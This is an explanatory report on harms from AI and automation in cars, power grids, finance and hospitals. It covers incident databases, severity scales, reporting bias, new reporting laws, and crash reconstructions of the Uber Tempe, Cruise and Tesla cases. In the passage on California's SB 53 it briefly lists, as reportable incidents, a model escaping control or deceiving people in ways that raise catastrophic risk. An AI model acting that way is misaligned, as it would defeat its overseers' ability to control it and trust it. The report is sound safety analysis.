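# Failures of AI and automation in transport, energy, finance and health: what incident records show about large-scale harm

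## What counts as an AI failure and how its harm is graded

Failures of AI and automation are events in which a machine that acts or advises with little human involvement injures people, damages property or stops a service that people depend on. They have happened in cars, aircraft, power grids, financial markets and hospitals, and some of the worst involved no artificial intelligence in today's sense. Regulators, universities and volunteers keep records of them. Anyone using those records to judge how much large-scale harm AI might do must decide early which events belong in them and how bad each one was.

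The events can differ greatly. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. and later reported no injuries (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and local media reported that passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

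An AI failure in a hospital may not involve an identifiable accident. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that a widely used computer score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed about two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients.

### The OECD definitions

The most widely cited definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health (including psychological harm), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property (including financial loss), communities or the environment.

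An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses belong here.

A serious AI incident must cause a death or serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, serious harm to property, communities or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may strain or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. There is no minimum number of deaths, so a failure that overwhelms the only clinic in a remote district could be a disaster with a handful of victims, even though a large city might absorb the same casualties without strain.

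Under these definitions, the Tempe crash is a serious incident but not a disaster. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) classifies the Wuhan stoppage as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. It was not a serious incident, since nobody died and the disruption was temporary. The sepsis score is harder to classify. A missed warning harms a patient only if doctors start treatment later than they would have with the warning. If they notice the infection anyway, the miss is at most a hazard. A study that compares the score with later diagnoses can therefore count the misses exactly without showing how many were incidents.

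A power disruption must be "irreversible" to count as serious in itself, so a blackout that darkens a country for a day and then ends counts only if it also causes deaths or harms property or communities. It must meet the same condition to count as a disaster, because every disaster must first be a serious incident.

Legislators have set very different thresholds for serious harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act includes serious harm to one person's health but doesn't say how a company should measure "serious". SB 53 sets precise and much higher thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Even if SB 53 applied to test cars, a crash like the one in Tempe, which killed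 one person, would fall far below its casualty threshold.

### The records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review submissions. Its entries had reached number 1697 in September 2026, according to its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups news articles by event and uses software to write each event's summary and the reason for calling it an incident or a hazard. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases, some 1,600, from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, kind of harm and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative explains in *How is AI harming us?*.

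These collections depend on what people choose to report or publish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually lack the sensitive internal material that would show why a system failed.

Registers that companies must fill in by law cover a narrower range of incidents. The US road safety agency collects crash reports from companies that run automated cars or sell advanced driver-assistance systems, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects its own from companies testing driverless cars in the state. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a large blackout, grid operators and their regulators publish reports that reconstruct the sequence of events, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Financial regulators give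 similar accounts of trading failures in the orders that accompany fines and settlements.

The same event can appear in several of these records. The Wuhan stoppage is in the OECD monitor and is also incident 1460 on the AI Incident Database's page *Entity: Baidu*, so adding the totals together would count some events more than once. It is also hard to tell how well any of these records measures risk.

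### Learned models, fixed rules and ordinary software

A learned model is a system whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. The sepsis score is a fairly simple statistical formula, but it counts as a learned model because its weights came from patient records. Fixed-rule automation acts without a human, following rules that engineers wrote. For example, a relay disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set limit. Ordinary software, such as a bookkeeping program, stores, calculates or transmits information and leaves people or other machines to act on the result. Errors in ordinary software can ruin people, just as bad models can.

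The records mix these kinds partly because they accept such a wide range of incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 export of the MIT tracker and describes its 1,498 incidents as involving "AI, algorithmic, or automated systems". Incident 3 in that export, dated 2018, covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control function with hand-written rules pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading. The entry lists airline passengers and crew as the harmed parties. Incident 1697 in the parent database concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, and there the system seems to have worked as intended.

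Products also combine all three kinds, and the journalists who supply most of the reports seldom learn which part failed. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to sort a portion of the database by hand. For them an AI harm needs someone or something that suffered it, a harmful event or condition, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. The word "direct" already makes this stricter than the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the results by sector:

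| Sector | Incidents annotated | Met CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 |

An incident can fail this test because it lacks AI, harm, or a direct link between them. The number of incidents that fail is therefore only an upper limit on the number that involved no AI. Still, changing the definition is enough to halve the number of health incidents.

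From here on, each case has the label of the component whose behaviour set off the harm, whatever else the product contains. If two components failed together, the case has both labels. If the evidence for the cause is thin, the label includes "probably".

The Wuhan stoppage shows why the rule is based on the component that failed. Robotaxis use learned models to recognise their surroundings, but this was probably a failure of fixed-rule automation. The police reported only a "system failure". According to a July 2026 column on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) (roughly, "A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a built-in "minimum risk" strategy that stopped each car where it stood. If so, the cars followed a rule that engineers had written for lost connections, and no learned model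 failed. The classification remains uncertain because the column cites no investigation.

How a system acquired its behaviour reveals little about how much control people had over it, and CSET's annotators record that control separately. Their autonomy scale has three levels: systems that operate with no simultaneous human oversight, systems that a person watches and can override, and systems that only make suggestions. The Tempe car, which had an operator on board, belongs in the middle group. The sepsis score, also a learned model, only made suggestions.

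### Grading severity

The MIT tracker grades harm on a scale of 1 to 5: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Its kinds of harm came from CSET, but CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity to future versions of its framework. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, added a severity scale with measurable criteria. His *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) lists the ten original kinds of harm: physical harm, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights breaches, privacy breaches and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists 13, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

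As Mylius described the tool in 2025, a language model makes two passes over each incident. It first summarises the reports and lists the harms by kind. It then rates each kind of harm using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had caused misclassifications.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes some of the criteria in adapted form. Minor harm includes injuries without deaths and regional traffic disruption. Severe financial loss runs from $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic loss originally began at $10 billion, but pilot testing suggested that this was too low because estimates of current damage already exceeded it, so the survey raised the threshold to $100 billion.

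With that much in hand, one can grade the Wuhan stoppage.

1. Physical harm: the police reported no injuries, so the grade is 1.
2. Infrastructure: a hundred stationary cars on a city's main roads are a regional disruption of traffic, which is a 2.
3. Property: the Phoenix column mentions several rear-end collisions, though the police statement, as Zhang relays it, does not. An earlier CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, counts limited damage to property as minor. A rater who believes the column gives a 2 and one who relies on the police gives a 1.
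4. Financial loss: Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service for more than three months, which must have cost money. Nobody has published a figure. The tracker's "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind, so the grade is 1.
5. The other six kinds: no reported harm, and a 1 for each.

The highest grade is 2. It would still have been 2 if a passenger had broken an arm climbing out into traffic, because injuries without deaths also count as minor. The grade for financial loss is 1 because the figure is missing, so it doesn't show that the loss was small.

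The highest levels of these scales each cover a wide range of harm. CSET's earlier scale rates a small number of deaths as "severe" and many deaths as "critical", its top level. The MIT tracker gives the Boeing entry a 4 for direct physical harm, one step below the top level, "catastrophic", although the two crashes killed 346 people. Either "catastrophic" requires greater harm than this, or the model scored the case too low.

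Grading errors are common enough to make the second explanation possible. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, more often for kinds of harm that depend on wording than for those that depend on numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test with only a handful of human raters. A language model judging reports of injuries from autonomous vehicles reached an average agreement of 0.69 with the raters, who reached 0.56 among themselves, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A single grade is therefore accurate to within about one level, and a one-level difference between two cases should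 carry little weight.

Better grading would not fix the scale's other limits. Mylius does not claim that scores are equivalent across kinds of harm, so a 3 for privacy and a 3 for physical harm can't be treated as equal amounts of harm. The scale also doesn't add harms together. Gomez and colleagues graded two cases, one of mass-produced sexual deepfakes and one of psychological harm from chatbots, that scored 3 for several kinds of harm but no higher for any, though regulators plainly treated both as severe. If a hospital scoring system slightly delayed treatment for thousands of patients, the scale would not add up those delays either, and because the tracker rates single incidents, they might not be recorded as an incident at all.

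### Exposure, rates and spread

Grades describe single events, so comparing systems also requires their exposure and harm rate. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients scored or orders sent. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. For example, someone who cooks every day has about thirty times the exposure to kitchen burns of someone who cooks once a month. If the daily cook burns a finger three times a year and the monthly cook once, the daily cook has more burns but a harm rate about ten times lower (3 in 365 against 1 in 12).

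One way harm becomes large is through common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, a rule or a supplier. Sharing can make simultaneous failure far more likely. Suppose each of a hundred taxis had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on a given evening. The chance of all hundred stopping on the same evening would be one in 10^300, which is effectively zero. If all of them instead relied on a single connection with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given evening, the whole fleet would stop about once every three years.

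In a cascade, each unit that stops puts more load on the others until they stop too, even if the units have no part in common. If four people are carrying a piano and one lets go, the other three each hold a third of the weight instead of a quarter, and if another slips, the last two each hold half. Both mechanisms can occur in one event. If many solar farms are set to disconnect at the same voltage, their simultaneous disconnection is a common-mode failure, and the overload on whatever is still connected can start a cascade.

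## What incident counts can and cannot measure

The number of incidents in a database can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because more of their failures get noticed. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that a raw count mixes all three and that nobody can separate them without further data. As an equation:

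reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

The first two factors multiply to give the number of harmful events. The third is the share of those events that are recorded. If the record lists no event more than once, the equation is true by definition.

Suppose a country's robotaxis drive 10 million miles in a year and injure 20 people. The press reports half of the injuries, so a database built from press reports gains 10 incidents. The next year the robotaxis drive 50 million miles and the database gains 30 incidents. If the press still reports half of the injuries, 60 people were hurt. Reports and injuries have both tripled, but mileage has grown fivefold, so the injury rate has fallen by 40%, from 2 to 1.2 per million miles.

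The 40% fall depends on the press still reporting half. If journalists had grown used to robotaxi crashes and covered only three in ten, 30 reports would mean 100 injuries, and the harm rate would still be 2. If they covered one in four, 30 reports would mean 120 injuries, and the harm rate would be 20% higher than before. A rise from 10 to 30 reports could therefore mean that the cars got safer, got less safe or stayed the same.

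### Which harms reach the press

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six things that must happen before a harm appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Because losses compound across the steps, 53% of harms reach the database if nine in ten pass each step, and fewer than 2% do if half pass each step.

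Sudden, dramatic harms with an obvious AI cause are the most likely to be recorded, especially if the victims speak English and have the means to publicise what happened. A fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates is a typical case. Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Failures revealed by lawsuits or academic studies, like those of the sepsis score, fall in between.

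These biases affect any comparison between sectors. In the part of the AI Incident Database that CSET annotated, transport incidents outnumbered finance incidents by four to one, but a crash is far easier to see than an unfair refusal of credit. The case studies by Abraham and colleagues give another rough breakdown. Of the roughly 1,200 incidents in the database in October 2025, 296 (about a quarter) involved deepfakes and 75 (about 6%) involved autonomous vehicles. The vehicle incidents averaged 7.5 press reports each (565 in total), compared with about 4.4 for the database as a whole.

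Even the totals depend heavily on how a database works. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared the two main collections in 2026, when the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap is duplication, because the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, and an article that appears a week later can create a second entry for the same event. The software also lets in stories about general trends. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends a good deal on what those people read.

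### Press counts against a mandatory register

In California, press counts can be checked against better data, which is rare. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days and their miles driven once a year. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of the 75 vehicle incidents found in press reports, which run from July 2014 to February 2025, with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. (They give the overlap as 85 months, but their dates span 74.) The press count never exceeded four incidents in a month, while the state's reached 22.

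The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. A straight-line relationship with one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared).

A constant reporting delay is not the main cause of the weak correlation. The average delay was 170 days, but shifting one series against the other by up to six months in either direction never gave a statistically significant result. The best match, at two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199. Delays that vary a lot between incidents could still weaken the correlation, because no single shift would correct them.

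The researchers also tested whether press counts could at least show what stage a risk had reached. During an epidemic, health officials declare phases from incomplete case counts, and the researchers proposed six similar phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used fixed rules to assign a phase to each month based on the level of incidents and their recent trend. When they applied the rules to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

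Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, which is close to chance. Agreement could not have exceeded 46%, because the press series had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that the state series never entered. But even in the other months, the phases matched only about a third of the time.

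This test may make the press look somewhat worse than it is. The 75 incidents seem to include some outside California and some in Teslas with a supervising driver, which the researchers excluded only in a later analysis. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing different vehicles in different places.

The state's mileage figures also allowed a calculation of incidents per mile from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count of incidents was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If there were no real trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274), so the decline is weak evidence of a real trend. Abraham and colleagues read it as a sign that the incident counts reflect growing fleets rather than worsening safety. However, dividing by miles adjusts only for how far the cars drove,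 not for changes in reporting. If journalists lost interest in minor crashes over those four years, the reported rate would fall even if the cars were no safer.

Over the decade, the press series repeatedly rose after a crisis and then fell back. Incidents rose sharply after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and again after the Tempe crash in 2018, each time returning to baseline within 6 to 12 months. Another surge followed an accident in October 2023 in which a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. The paper attributes the declines to pressure from regulators, courts and public opinion on a few identifiable companies. Uber, for example, suspended all its autonomous driving after Tempe. Deepfakes have no comparable operator to pressure, and the paper finds that their risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

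The explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Mileage figures start only in December 2020, so the 2016 and 2018 cycles are in raw counts, unadjusted for distance driven. Reports fall when a company parks its fleet after a death, even if the cars are as dangerous as before. They also fall when the press moves on to another story. Over the full period, 57% of months had no incidents, so "recovery" often just means a return to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the record is too sparse to properly fill the later phases of their scheme.

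They think people who know an industry can learn more from the same reports. Using only the AI Incident Database, they picked out the first incident involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in 2016, then Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They say these events identify two of the most important shifts in the state's collision data. They had already seen that data when they chose the events, so the test was not blind.

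### What companies tell investors

Company filings are another possible source besides press reports. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in these filings. Of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they linked 307 to 21 listed companies. For each linked incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the following twelve months.

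Companies identified 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings. In three more cases, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the incident, which brings the total to seven at most. For 278 incidents, the filings had only general language about AI risks, and that language covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved in just 84 of them. The researchers found nothing related to the other 22. They also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures their search had missed.

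The incidents that did appear had mostly cost a lot of money or gone to court. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors disclosed two Cruise accidents, one of them with a restructuring adjustment of $478 million. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 most severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least severe, which is too few to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

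None of this shows that companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a terrible injury to one person may not affect the accounts of a company the size of Alphabet, which had 86 of the 307 incidents. The study also began with incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many failures only the companies know about.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

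Incomplete data can still support some conclusions about trends. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a procedure for working out which ones. The analyst first writes down a question that specifies the subjects, the circumstances, the events to count and the period, such as "Among driverless taxis carrying passengers in California, how many injure someone per year?" Writing the question down stops the analyst from adding test cars or near misses to the count halfway through.

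The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as a crash register, are the best evidence, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources and then expert judgement. Incident databases usually give only a minimum for harm, because the true number can't be lower than the number recorded. The analyst can be only as confident in the result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

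If harm has grown faster than exposure, the harm rate has risen. The direction of the harm rate and the direction of exposure together give one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm rate | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising | Falling | Targeted measures |
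| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue as before |

The robotaxis in the earlier example would count as "mitigating" even though injuries tripled. A trajectory does not measure the amount of harm, so it is useful only alongside the estimates it is based on.

Those estimates may be badly wrong, so the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each one. A factor of 2 around 60 injuries, for instance, means a 95% range from 30 to 120. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from all the ranges and calculates how often each trajectory comes up. Draws in which either trend is nearly flat (within about 5%) count as unclassifiable. In the paper's main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, "mitigating" came up in 58.6% of draws.

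Under the framework, analysts should abstain if the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on a range. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

The main advantage of comparing two periods is that a constant bias cancels out. If the press reports a tenth of injuries in both years, reports grow at the same rate as injuries. The comparison is unreliable if the chance of being reported changes, and press attention to a new technology seldom stays constant for long. It also misses anything that rises and falls within a single period. A surge and recovery like those after the Tesla and Tempe crashes might not show up in a comparison of yearly totals.

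### Which sectors have a register

Mandatory registers do the most to remove doubt about whether incidents are reported. The United States has them for cars and medical devices. The Federal Aviation Administration also tracks aviation incidents, but the federal government has no central database for AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The car and device registers cover crashes and faulty devices whether or not AI was involved, so someone still has to identify the cases that involved it.

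Incident records are less complete in other sectors. The official reports on blackouts and trading failures cover only the largest events or those that led to penalties, so they can't be used to count how often such failures happen. HCLTech, a technology services company, says in *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* that US finance has no consistent way to identify or disclose AI incidents. Failures of hospital risk scores are hard to count even where a register exists, because staff can't report a missed warning that nobody noticed.

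Calculating a harm rate from a register also requires a measure of exposure. California requires reports of both collisions and mileage, a combination that Abraham and colleagues describe as unavailable for other AI incidents.

### The new reporting laws

Three recent laws, in the EU, California and New York, require reports about AI specifically. No other jurisdiction had such a requirement as of May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

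| Law | Who must report | Reporting duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that provide them | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The companies that provide them | From 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable "frontier" models | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | From January 2027 |

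When the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out, the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems was set to start in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

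ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list incident reporting among the provisions postponed in the revised timetable, so on paper the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't yet apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the duties that start on the later dates. In late July 2026, the Commission had still not published its final guidance on incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

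Once the EU duty takes effect, companies will have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). National authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as the only supervisor for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

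The two state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues divide into four groups: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York dropped its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and adopted California's definition. Neither law would cover a robotaxi that stops on a highway, a relay that disconnects a generator or a risk score that misses sepsis, unless the system ran on a frontier model.

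None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports they receive. Regulators may therefore learn of many more incidents while the public databases still depend on the press.

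## Cars that crash one at a time

Automated cars are better documented than most automated systems. Researchers can use the federal crash register and the mileage that one company publishes, and investigators have reconstructed a few crashes to the hundredth of a second.

### How an automated car decides to brake

An automated car repeats the same loop many times a second. Its sensors (cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect objects, and software labels and tracks them. The software then predicts where each object will go, plans a path and speed that avoid it, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Learned models usually do the labelling and much of the predicting, while engineers write many of the limits on braking by hand. An error early in the loop can affect every later step. For example, if the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian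 will stand still, it may not plan to slow the car.

Cars differ in who is supposed to catch such an error. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Driverless operation needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a mapped city in good weather. Engineers call this Level 4, which is the highest level on the road today according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Test cars fall between the two, because their makers intend them to drive alone but still rely on a person to catch their mistakes.

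### Tempe, second by second

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 was a test car of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was crossing the road with her bicycle at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk.

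| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Next lane or stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
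| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A single position doesn't show direction, so the software treated her as stationary until it had more data. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, but she was walking across the lanes the whole time. The software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

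The braking failure came from a rule that made the car wait one second in any emergency that called for hard braking. Uber's engineers added it because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the software checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over, though no alert sounded. The car would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if it could still avoid a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

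Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second suppression began. If it had started braking then, it would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to act, but at much less than the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

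The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes, including from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. Long, uneventful supervision makes people stop watching, and the operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

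The case therefore has two labels, learned model and fixed-rule automation. Uber later changed both parts, so that the software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and could brake hard to make a crash less severe.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a programmed manoeuvre to pull out of traffic. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, and Teoh and colleagues judged that the dragging probably caused some of them.

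Both labels probably apply here too, because a perception error triggered a rule that suited a different kind of crash. Stopping immediately would have been right in San Francisco but blocked the highways in Wuhan, so no fallback is safe unless the car first correctly identifies what has happened.

A mandatory register depends on operators to describe their own crashes honestly. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency, left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played video over poor connections and didn't point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report.

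### Tesla's drivers and robotaxis

NHTSA closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It covered 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023, in which 29 people died. In some of them, another vehicle hit the Tesla. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, killing 14 people and injuring 49.

In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The same problem arose in Tempe, where the inattentive person was a paid operator rather than a customer. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on attention were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings, but crashes continued in updated cars, and the agency opened a second investigation into whether the fix worked. The label for this case is "learned model", although the agency's central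 finding concerned supervision.

None of these counts is a harm rate, and a system being on during a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash. The public can rarely check. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deadly crashes in federal records where companies had redacted much of the detail. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system.)

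*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a critic's newsletter, Motorhead (2026), counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment from January to September 2026 and argues that FSD crashes are growing faster than miles driven. Some of the faster growth may be due to harder roads, since city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year.

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles by November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. The article's adjusted estimate for human drivers is one every 200,000 miles. Each robotaxi also carried an employee ready to intervene, which makes its record look even worse by comparison.

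But the comparison isn't fair to Tesla either, because federal rules require reports of bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't mention. When Teoh and colleagues read 736 such reports on Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024, they thought a reasonable person might have called the police about only 22%. If the same share applied to Tesla's nine crashes, two would be comparable, or about one every 250,000 miles. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, but nine crashes are too few for a reliable comparison.

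Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes by January 2026, two of them involving minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote employee was driving. In one of these, the employee drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

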